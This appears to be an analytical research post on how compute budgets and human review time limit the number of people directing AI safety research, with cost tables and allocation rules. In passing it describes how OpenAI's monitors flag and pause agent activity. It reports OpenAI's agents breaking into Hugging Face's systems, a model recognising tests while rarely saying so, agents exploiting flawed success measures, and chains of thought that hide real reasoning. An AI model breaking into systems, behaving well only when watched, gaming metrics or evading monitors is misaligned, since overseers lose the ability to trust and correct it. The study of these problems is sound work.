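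OpenAI apparently never settled what the promise meant. One person told Fortune that it could have meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years. If the invented laboratory had only its 10,000 chips, 20% would support 20 safety directors at the minimum of 100 chips each, while 5% would support five and 1–2% only one or two. The pledge also covered only compute secured by July 2023. If a company's stock of chips tripled after such a pledge, 20% of the original stock would be less than 7% of the new total.

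In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of the company's compute, but for safety measures in general, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. A company could keep such a pledge by running software that checks customers' conversations for misuse, without giving safety researchers any compute.

### What Anthropic's 6% covers

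Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used 6% of its compute for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations as examples of what the company counts as safety work.

News outlets disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Infobae and an Israeli report, Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, say that 12% of the compute for research led by AI agents went to safety. If so, safety's share of compute was about twice as large in agent-led research as in Anthropic's research overall. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that AI-driven work of every kind made up 12% of research compute, in which case the figure would not measure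 safety work. The first reading is more likely, since two outlets gave it within days of the announcement, while EconoTimes wrote more than a month later.

The 6% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%, because it is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the compute that serves customers. If research and development used half of a company's chips, that 6% would be 3% of the total.

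On the other hand, 6% may understate safety's share of the compute used for experiments. Infobae reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. If the research total includes that training, safety's share of the total is smaller than its share of experiments. For example, if a laboratory has 10,000 chips for research and development, uses 4,000 for its main training run and gives safety 600, safety gets 6% of the total but 10% of the 6,000 left for experiments.

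A single week may also be unrepresentative, since one large evaluation could noticeably raise the share. The figure also doesn't show how many people decide how to use the compute, since 600 chips could support six directors with 100 each or one with all 600.

Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like this one. It also expects the numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down together.

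### More safety researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI hasn't given a similar breakdown of its compute, but it reports how much time its staff spend on safety. From January to September 2026, the workweeks it documented for safety and alignment rose by 77%, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires and to researchers who moved from other work. Growth picked up after July, when the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

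Compute for safety would also have had to grow by 77% to give each person as much as before. A team of ten with 1,000 chips has 100 per member. If the team grows by 77% without getting more chips, each member has about 56, which is below the invented laboratory's minimum. Hiring could then reduce the number of meaningful roles, at least if the team shares its chips equally.

The number of safety researchers has also grown over a longer period. Transformer estimates that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times as many did by 2025.

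The break-in also changed which work at OpenAI could use the newest models. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs that tested safety and security improvements, according to OpenAI's September report. The total was small, because the company had just restricted this kind of training. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into its new, more secure computing environments ahead of other work. This kind of priority can matter as much as extra chips to someone studying the newest model.

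### Monitoring is a separate cost

Safety research and monitoring both use compute, but only research needs someone to choose what to investigate. Researchers study questions such as why a model cheats, while monitoring systems check models as they work and raise an alarm if they do something dangerous.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's monitoring system. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or short piece of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine what the model did and any visible reasoning. If these systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

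OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it watches, though the share varies a lot between workloads. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this doesn't mean OpenAI devotes 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was also for 20%, but the match is a coincidence.

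In August, OpenAI's monitoring system covered all training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Monitoring therefore probably uses more compute in total than it did in August.

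In the invented laboratory, the directors' agents use 4,000 chips, and monitoring would take another 800. If the agents' compute doubled, monitoring would take 1,600 chips, but the laboratory would have no more safety directors.

If the compute for monitoring comes out of a safety team's budget, the team can support less research. A team with enough chips for ten research directions, say 1,000, could support only two if monitoring used 800 of them. OpenAI's August post doesn't say which budget covers monitoring. A company that reported only a single figure for "safety compute" could raise it every year by increasing monitoring, without giving its safety researchers any more compute.

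Monitoring mostly creates work for reviewers, who decide whether an alarm is false. But a person who investigates which kinds of sabotage the detectors miss is directing research and needs compute for experiments.

### Dividing 1,000 chips among 20 overseers

An *overseer* is a human on a safety team who directs or reviews the work of AI research agents. No AI company appears to have published a rule for how its safety team divides compute among overseers. The reports about Superalignment come closest, but they describe how an executive answered the team's requests for compute, not how the team divided its share. The comparison below therefore uses invented numbers and four common ways to divide a scarce resource.

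A safety team has 1,000 chips and 20 overseers, all of whom want to direct research. As before, a research direction needs at least 100 chips, so the team can support at most ten directions at a time.

If the team divides its chips equally, each of the 20 overseers gets 50. Experiments of that size are too small to be informative, so the team has no viable direction even though every chip is in use. The overseers could instead pair up, much as researchers at Google Brain pooled their credits. That would make ten viable directions, with two people sharing the decisions on each.

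Alternatively, a panel could review 20 proposals and give 100 chips to each of the best ten. Ten overseers would then have a meaningful role. The other ten could still check agents' work or help with someone else's project, but would have no experiments of their own.

The team could also divide the chips according to past results. Suppose five overseers have records three times as strong as those of the other 15. With proportional shares, the five get 100 chips each and the others get about 33. Only the five can pursue viable directions, and half of the chips go to people who have too few to learn anything. The team could avoid this by giving 100 chips to each of the ten people with the best records and none to the rest.

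The last option is a common pool with a queue. An overseer waits her turn, uses 100 chips for a month and then goes to the back of the line. If there are 20 overseers and ten can use chips at once, each has chips half the time.

| Rule | Chips per overseer | Viable directions at a time | Overseers who direct research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares, pooled in pairs | 100 per pair | 10 | 20, in pairs |
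| Review of proposals | 100 for ten, none for ten | 10 | 10 |
| Proportional to past results | 100 for five, 33 for fifteen | 5 | 5 |
| Common pool with a queue | 100 every other month | 10 | 20, half of the time |

A queue for chips seems to give 20 people a meaningful role when there are only enough chips for ten, but each person makes progress at half the speed. That is acceptable for many questions, because a researcher can use a month without chips to study her results and plan the next experiment. It works badly if an experiment has to run for several months without a break, or if the company needs an answer before it releases a model, because a team that finishes its tests after the release can only report a danger that customers already face.

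Agents can prepare experiments all night, so an overseer who uses many of them could also fill the queue with jobs she hasn't thought about much. The team would need to limit how many jobs each person can have in the queue at once.

### Variety, newcomers and independent checks

A safety team has good reason to try several approaches, because nobody knows which will work on future models. Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in January that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models weren't really superhuman yet. If he is right, success on today's models is weak evidence that a method will work later, and the team should be careful about allocating compute based on past results.

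A review panel can reduce the variety of research even if it judges each proposal fairly. If reviewers find one approach most convincing, the top ten proposals may be ten versions of it. The panel can avoid this by choosing the ten as a group and asking what each would add to the other nine.

Newcomers do worst when teams allocate compute by past results, because they have no record and can't build one without compute. When a panel reviews proposals, a newcomer with a good one has a chance, though well-known names may influence the panel. A queue gives her the same access as everyone else, which is its main advantage for a fast-growing team. Equal shares do too, but that doesn't help her when every share is too small.

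Compute for independent checking is harder to protect. An overseer who repeats a colleague's experiment may use another 100 chips only to confirm a result that the team already believes. Reviewers looking for new ideas would probably rank her proposal low, and she may earn little credit under a measure of past results if she finds nothing wrong. Yet undetected errors can be harmful. Transformer cites a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that contained clear evidence of fraud but helped to guide research for nearly 20 years. It also describes a study in which language models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they were, so if agents run the experiments and write up the results, overseers need more than the agents' own assurances.

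The person who checks a result also shouldn't depend on the person who produced it for compute. The same principle applies at the company level. An executive in charge of a new model has a reason to refuse if that executive decides whether the safety team gets enough chips to test it thoroughly.

A team could combine these rules by giving 800 chips to the eight best proposals and having the remaining 12 overseers queue for the other 200. Each of the 12 would get 100 chips for two months a year, which might be enough for a newcomer to test an idea or for a sceptic to repeat someone else's experiment. But two of the ten directions that review alone would have funded would get no continuous budget.

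Any such rule protects overseers only if the company's leaders respect it. Few safety researchers have as much bargaining power as Noam Shazeer had when Google paid $2.7 billion to bring him back. Less than two years later, Google cut the compute of one of his teams in favour of another project, as Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports.

### Moving compute out of capabilities research

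The team can't support more than ten directions at once with 1,000 chips, however it divides them. Supporting more would take more chips, possibly from capabilities research, which tries to make models more powerful. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies slow down by moving compute from this research to other uses, and that outsiders verify the move.

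Each company would record all the compute it uses in a database. For research, an entry would name the person responsible, the chips, the code and data, and any agent that started the job. Staff and AI systems would then classify the work as capabilities or non-capabilities. Every two weeks, the company might publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as non-capabilities. An outside auditor would check them.

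The two give a hypothetical example of how a company divides its compute before and after such a slowdown. Capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. The share left for everything else rises from 15% to 29%. Before the slowdown, research that doesn't improve capabilities gets only 4% of the company's compute. If that research received the whole 14-point gain, its share would rise to 18%.

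For a company with 25,000 chips, 4% is 1,000, the same number the safety team had in the earlier example. If safety work received the entire new share of 18%, the team would have 4,500 chips, enough for 45 directions of 100 chips each. All 20 overseers could then direct research with 225 chips apiece, and the number of capable people would become the limit instead of compute. The team could get at most 4,500 chips in this example. If the company used the extra 14 points for monitoring instead, the team could still support only ten directions.

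These numbers depend heavily on how capabilities research is defined. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder for a company to cheat by hiding capabilities research under another name, which is one of the tactics they list. But it would also affect many safety projects. If a director finds that corrected programming exercises stop a model from cheating, the exercises probably make the model a better programmer too. Her project could then count as capabilities research, and she would have to compete for chips in the category that the company is cutting. Anthropic's figure for safety might also be lower than 6% under this definition.

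Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the 4% that goes to non-capabilities research in their example. The figures could then show that a company had cut capabilities research from 66% to 20%, but not whether its safety researchers had gained any compute.

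The database might be more useful for finding out how many people direct safety research. It would list the person responsible for each research job, so an auditor could count the safety staff who had enough compute for a viable direction. The auditor would still have to ask whether those people had chosen the experiments or only signed for work that agents had started.

A restriction on capabilities research won't by itself give safety teams more compute. When OpenAI limited work on Astra in August, most of the chips went to other models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats this as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves even at a company that wanted it to work. OpenAI says discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how best to use the restricted compute.

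Under an earlier proposal from IFP, an American think tank, if automated AI research passed a certain level of risk, policymakers would encourage companies to move compute and talent to other work, such as serving users and developing new applications. That might slow the dangerous research, but it wouldn't give a safety team the chips to support one more director.

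## Does alignment research use enough compute for the limit to bind?

Most published alignment projects need so little compute that a safety team would run short of people before it ran short of chips. Compute limits how many people can direct research mainly when they want to train a model differently from the start, or when a result is weak evidence until someone repeats it on a very large model.

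The safety team with 1,000 chips could support only ten directions because the example set a minimum of 100 chips per direction. A hundred chips running for a month provide about 73,000 chip-hours. Many real projects use less than a tenth of that.

Published costs probably understate how expensive alignment research is. Researchers choose projects they can afford, so a question that needs 10,000 chips usually goes unstudied, and its cost never appears in the literature. Some papers also leave failed attempts out of their totals.

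### Theory and tests of behaviour

Theory and threat analysis need almost no experiment compute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), for example, argues that agents doing alignment research could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Developing an argument like this may take some agent inference compute, but no training runs. The minimum budget *c* is then close to zero, so *C*/*c* puts no practical limit on the number of directors.

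Behavioural tests usually take little compute too. A researcher sends prompts to a model through the same interface customers use and records what it does. The compute that produces the answers is experiment compute, even if the researcher pays for it by the token. There seems to be no published figure for the cost of a typical project.

Some tests use much more compute, because a defence is convincing only if it has withstood strong attacks. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse. The project used about 5,200 chip-hours, roughly 80% of them for crafting attacks and only 6% for training models.

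### Looking inside models

Interpretability researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. People are more likely to understand these features than the raw activity. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), training 30 autoencoders on two chips took about 17 hours (34 chip-hours) for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 60 hours (120 chip-hours) for one with 9 billion.

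A thorough job takes far more compute. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), a team trained autoencoders on every layer of two small Google models and on some layers of a 27-billion-parameter one. This took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. But the team released the autoencoders for anyone to use, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a successor from Google that covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A director can now study those models without using compute to train the autoencoders.

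No laboratory appears to have published the cost of similar work on a frontier model.

### Fine-tuning and Anthropic's automated researchers

Fine-tuning studies start from an existing model, so they avoid the cost of pretraining. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tests ways to keep a model that learns one narrow bad behavior from misbehaving more widely. The reported experiments took about 1,000 chip-hours, and each ran on a single chip. At $2.50 an hour, the H100 price used earlier, they would cost about $2,500.

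Anthropic has published two studies in which agents did this kind of work. The first, from April 2026, was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The strong model's performance is scored on a scale where 0 means it does no better than its teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

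In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people tune existing methods for seven days, which produced a best score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. This includes both the agents' own inference and the models they trained, and the study doesn't separate the two.

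The second study, from August, allows a rough separation. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten failures in small models. (Anthropic's blog has the study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.) The ten were:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with users when they are wrong
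- giving in to jailbreaks
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing
- seeking power
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, trained the model with each one for about 30 minutes on a single H200 (a successor to the H100), and tested it on three to five benchmarks. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

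The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Researchers at the leading laboratories might also have done better. Anthropic's prominent figures for deception, 85% for the agents and 20% for people, exaggerate the gap further because they compare the agents' best methods with the average of six human proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%.

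### Which costs more, the agents or the experiments?

The agents in the August study cost about $4 an hour each in inference, so five of them cost at most $960 over 48 hours. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, or about $190 at $2.50 an hour. Even if testing tripled the chip time, the experiments would cost about $560. So on small models, the agents probably cost more than the experiments. The study's human researchers earned $150 an hour, so one of their ideas could cost $1,200.

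On larger models, chips become a bigger expense than the agents' inference. Chen and colleagues also had 12 agents work for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another 12 on one with 72 billion. Each agent had eight H100s, so each group of 12 used about 16,100 chip-hours, worth $40,000, before counting the machines that scored the results. If each agent again cost $4 an hour, inference for each group came to about $8,000.

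An experiment that uses little compute can also miss side effects. In the main study, the agents' methods had to pass a check that they hadn't damaged the model's general abilities. The score for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Every method still passed, because a test of 200 prompts was too small to distinguish a drop of that size from chance. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many prompts. Showing that a method does no harm therefore requires more compute than finding one that works.

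### Changes to full training runs

Some alignment ideas concern the text a model learns from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and articles about badly behaved AI make a model behave badly. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in how much text about AI they had learned from. When documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1% of the training text, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on one set of questions.

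Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours. Doing all four from scratch would take about 80,000, slightly more than the invented minimum of 100 chips for a month. The actual total was lower because the unaltered model reused an existing checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training).

The table shows how many projects of each kind a team could complete in a month with 1,000 chips, or 730,000 chip-hours. It covers only experiment compute and treats all chips as equal, though some of the projects used older ones.

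| Project | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour | Projects a month on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 autoencoders on a 2-billion-parameter model | 34 | $85 | over 20,000 |
| Agents' search for a fix to one failure in a small model | up to about 225 | $560 | over 3,000 |
| Study of defences against emergent misalignment | 1,000 | $2,500 | 730 |
| Study of resistance to jailbreaks | 5,200 | $13,000 | 140 |
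| Agents' week of work on a 72-billion-parameter model | 16,100 | $40,000 | 45 |
| Four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch | 80,000 | $200,000 | 9 |

### How many directors could a small budget support?

If the 1,000 chips are divided equally, each of the safety team's 20 overseers gets 36,500 chip-hours a month. That share was too small under the invented minimum, but at the costs in the table, all 20 could direct research, because each could complete any project except the last within a month, and the last in a little over two.

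Wen and colleagues also say that a shortage of human researchers limits alignment work today, and that they themselves have "far more exciting research directions than researchers".

Agents could change this by raising the span of direction, *s*. One person could set ten teams of agents on ten questions about 72-billion-parameter models. At 96 chips per team, they would use 960 chips, almost all of the hardware that the 20 overseers share. The other 19 overseers could still do useful work with a few chips each, but the person with ten teams would have a good argument for keeping the 960.

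At frontier scale, a safety team may not have enough compute for even one controlled experiment. The hypothetical laboratory's main training run uses 4,000 chips, so the safety team couldn't run a second copy for comparison even with all its chips. A director could still ask the company to add something to the main run, such as extra training text, which would take little additional compute. But without a second run that leaves the text out, nobody can be sure what difference it made.

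### Do results on small models carry over?

The low costs in the table are misleading if a method that works on a small model fails on the models people are worried about. A cheap project would then need an expensive follow-up, and the minimum budget would have to cover both.

In the August study, the agents' methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones they had used, which is somewhat reassuring. But the original models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, so the study tested the methods on moderately larger models, not frontier ones.

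The April study is less encouraging. One of the agents' leading methods had scored 0.78 on the small models, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. The method relied on the model's own preferences between two answers, and these were too weak on the production data to help. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. A single trial can't show that such methods generally fail, but it does show that success on a small model doesn't guarantee success at production scale.

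A small model can also make a good idea look bad, as in the GPT-2 example from Forethought's interviews. In the April study, methods that used reinforcement learning mostly failed, perhaps because the models were too weak for them.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short comments into a model's training text, written in the voice of an assistant with the values the researchers wanted the model to have. It compared adding the comments from the beginning of training with adding them only near the end. With 1.7 billion parameters and about 790 chip-hours per run, starting early reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by about 4 points more than starting late. With 3 billion parameters, five times as much text and about 6,300 chip-hours per run, the advantage was 19 points. A director with only enough compute for the smaller run might reasonably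 have concluded that starting early wasn't worth doing.

That result also casts doubt on a way of saving compute. Tice and colleagues found that changing only the last 10% of the first stage of training captured most of the benefit, which might cut the compute for a run from 20,000 chip-hours to about 2,000. Minder and colleagues found that starting late was enough to make models resist jailbreaks, but it barely helped them follow written principles and didn't improve their choices in the dilemmas. The two studies used different texts and different tests, so both may be right, but a director can't assume that changing only the last part of the stage will be enough.

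The compute needed to check results can determine how many directors a team supports. Suppose each director completes one project of 1,000 chip-hours a month, and half of these projects need a larger test. If the larger test takes 16,000 chip-hours, each director needs an average of 9,000 chip-hours a month, and a team with 1,000 chips can support 81 directors. If the test takes 80,000 chip-hours, the team can support 17, and if it takes 800,000, only one.

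A laboratory can avoid part of this problem by working on a large model directly. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The study doesn't report how many chips this took, and it measured only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. But it suggests a safety director may be able to do useful experiments on a very capable model without paying to train one.

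### Researchers outside the laboratories

An outsider couldn't have run the Opus 4.8 experiment with any number of chips, because only Anthropic has the checkpoint. Outside researchers can test a frontier model's behavior through its public interface, but they usually can't retrain it freely or examine its internal activity.

Researchers outside the big AI companies can raise a fair amount of compute. Tice works at one outside group, Geodesic Research, and most of the other people on the project were at universities or other outside groups. Together they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Outsiders can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download, retrain and look inside, such as the 72-billion-parameter model in the August study.

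A grant for chips could therefore allow more people outside the laboratories to direct alignment research on questions that can be answered by studying open-weight models. To study a particular frontier model, they would first need the company's permission.

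## Could human attention or judgement limit the number of directors before compute does?

Many alignment projects use so few chips that a safety team may run short of something else before compute. One view is that human attention is scarcer than compute because agents produce more work than their directors can follow, in which case laboratories would need more people. Another view is that AI systems will become better than people at choosing experiments, so laboratories will need fewer directors however many chips they have.

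### More agents than a person can follow

By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The four-agent figure is an average of daily peaks, according to The Rundown AI, so these researchers may have run fewer agents for most of the day. Similar counts that OpenAI published in September included subagents, which other agents start, so someone with sixteen agents might have given instructions to only three or four of them.

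Total running time gives a better idea of the load. At October's rate of roughly eight agent-workdays per day worked, a researcher who spent an eight-hour day only supervising would have one hour for every eight hours of agent work. In practice she would have less, because she also has meetings to attend and experiments to plan.

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a 2026 research agenda, argues that human attention and decision-making will become the scarce resource as agents do more of the research. Its author and other researchers already have trouble managing a handful of agents, and sometimes fail to notice when an agent exploits a flawed measure of success. This evidence is only personal experience. The agenda calls for user studies to find out which tools would help.

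The agenda distinguishes destination-focused from direction-focused research. In destination-focused research, the researcher knows what a finished result looks like, such as a training script that runs without crashing, so she mainly has to check the output. In direction-focused research, she picks a path, perhaps because a result looks odd, without knowing where it leads. She then also has to understand the route the agents took, including which paths they abandoned and why.

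For example, a director might ask her agents to find out why a model cheats on programming exercises. Some agents study the exercises, others study the rewards, and each group splits its question into smaller ones. If the code that counts the cheating has a fault, every branch that relies on those counts is unreliable, and she may have to trace the problem back through several layers of work. She must also decide which branches should get more chips, without a common score for comparing them.

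The agenda's author believes that capabilities research relies more on destination-focused work, while safety research gains most from exploration. If so, directing safety research takes more human attention per chip, and a safety team needs more directors than a capabilities team with the same compute.

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) gives several reasons why alignment research is hard to check. Capabilities researchers can often score a method automatically, for example by running the code a model writes, but honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to define and score. Alignment also raises conceptual questions, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

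Models can also recognise tests. When Anthropic tested its Mythos model, detectors reading its internal activity found signs that it recognised the test in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. A good score may therefore show only that a model behaves well when it recognises a test. Still, some alignment problems have usable scores, including the ten failures in Anthropic's study of automated researchers, so the amount of checking needed varies between research directions.

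### How much would people have to read?

Lermen also estimates how much output humans would have to supervise. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 agents and each produces 1,000 tokens a second. Together they write almost a trillion tokens a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week gets through 600,000 words, so 1,000 such people read an average of about 86 million words a day. The agents write roughly 10,000 times as much. (A token is usually a little shorter than a word, but that hardly matters next to a factor of 10,000.)

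On these numbers, one agent writes about as much as 1,000 full-time readers can read, and reading everything would take around ten million people. No laboratory could hire that many, so the estimate is a poor argument for employing more directors. Lermen uses it to argue that AI systems would have to summarise the work before humans saw it. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, about 3.3 times a year, the factor of 10,000 becomes about a million within four years.

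The estimate assumes that agents write at full speed around the clock and have enough compute for their experiments. But even if they wrote only a hundredth as much, they would still produce 100 times what the 1,000 people could read.

The number of directors a laboratory needs depends more on how long a person takes to understand an experiment well enough to decide what to do next than on how much there is to read. Nobody directs research by reading everything. The head of a biology laboratory, for example, doesn't watch every measurement.

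### Review time and the span of direction

The more time each experiment takes to review, the less compute one director can use well. Suppose a director has five hours a day for review, and each experiment uses 10 chips for a day. If she needs 15 minutes per experiment, she can review 20 experiments a day, which together use 200 chips. The table shows how many directors the invented laboratory would need to use its 10,000 chips well.

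| Review time per experiment | Experiments per director per day | Span of direction, in chips | Directors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 | 50 | 200 |
| 15 minutes | 20 | 200 | 50 |
| 3 minutes | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

At an hour per experiment, one person can follow only 50 chips, half of what an informative research direction needs in this laboratory. Two people would have to share each direction, so the laboratory would need 200 directors for 100 directions. If it had 60 directors, they could follow only 3,000 of its chips.

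Larger experiments make attention less of a limit. If each experiment used 100 chips instead of 10 and still took an hour to review, a director could oversee work on 500 chips instead of 50. Attention is therefore most likely to be the limit in teams that run many small experiments, which many alignment researchers do. A team training a few large models would probably run out of chips first.

### Letting AI systems do the checking

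An AI reviewer could let each director oversee more experiments by checking the agents' code and statistics and passing on only the points that need a decision. If this cut a director's time per experiment from 15 minutes to 3, the laboratory would need 10 directors instead of 50. Better review tools would make human attention less scarce, but they would also weaken the case for employing more humans.

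AI-assisted review may let more errors through. Suppose one experiment in ten has a serious fault. A careful director who checks 20 experiments a day herself finds both faulty ones. With an AI reviewer that catches 90% of faults, she handles 100 a day, but one of the ten faulty ones gets past the reviewer. If she also checks ten experiments at random, she will catch that one only about one day in ten.

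A single error can affect a lot of later work. On 6 October, OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it. It revised 14 others that day and made further corrections later in the month. Mathematics is easier to check than most AI research, and OpenAI had published formal versions of many of the proofs.

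Lermen sees several weaknesses in AI review. One common method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But models don't always write down the reasoning they use, and agents seeking efficiency might build models that reason in a form people can't read. Human reviewers also tend to stop double-checking once the first few rounds have gone well, as they do with other kinds of automation. The laboratory would also need an AI reviewer it could trust, and producing one is itself a goal of alignment research.

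### What agents do without a director

If AI systems could make a director's decisions well, human attention would matter much less. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, using a method they call a "shadow evaluation". They asked researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave the questions to AI agents. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't find the answers online. The agents had thousands of dollars for AI models and compute, and six days to produce a paper. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

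The researchers spent more than a hundred hours studying the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of low-quality or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. AI review tools flagged many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and persisting with unpromising directions.

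Both runs ended with hours left and less than half of the API budget (the money for using AI models) spent. The agents could see their spending, and the researchers had encouraged them to use the whole budget, so a larger one probably would not have helped. A human director who checked in once a day might have noticed the poor data and kept the better ideas from being dropped. The spending figure excludes experiment compute, so it can't show whether more chips would have made a difference.

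Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that core members of the team are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, and they sought collaborators who didn't all share it. The team disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their early ideas. A reader suggested that some failures, such as poor use of time, might come from the software that organises the agents' work. If so, better software could fix them without a better model.

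TasteVal rates AI judgement more favourably, but mostly on problems with a clear score. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide what would count as progress and whether to persist with an idea. The shadow evaluations also came out in July, before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in TasteVal. Both results are compatible with a laboratory where humans choose the questions and agents choose many of the experiments. Each director could then handle more compute, so the laboratory would still need human directors, but fewer of them.

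### Where OpenAI's ideas come from

OpenAI's staff describe a similar division of work, in which people still come up with most of the core ideas, though Codex contributed to some of those behind GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, staff think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Even the researcher who doubted that this advantage would last claimed to judge ideas better than AI for now.

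OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives some grounds for that doubt. In it, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to OpenAI's most recent models, although he attributes most of this year's acceleration in pre-training to long-term research and investment in compute. He also writes that AI suddenly became useful in mathematics. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year when, after an upgrade, they began producing one groundbreaking result after another.

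Pachocki thinks pre-training research could see a similar "avalanche" of advances as early as 2027. He notes that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, so having many good ideas might at first make experiment compute scarcer. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough for the company to use all of the potential speed-up in pre-training. Safety teams might then need human directors for longer than pre-training teams.

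### How automation changes the value of each person

Karthik Tadepalli models this process in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. His model divides research into many tasks that can't easily replace one another. AI systems can do a share α of the tasks, and only humans can do the rest. Better *capability* raises α, while better *efficiency* means each chip gets more done on the tasks AI can already do. The chips in the model run agents, so the model leaves out experiment compute.

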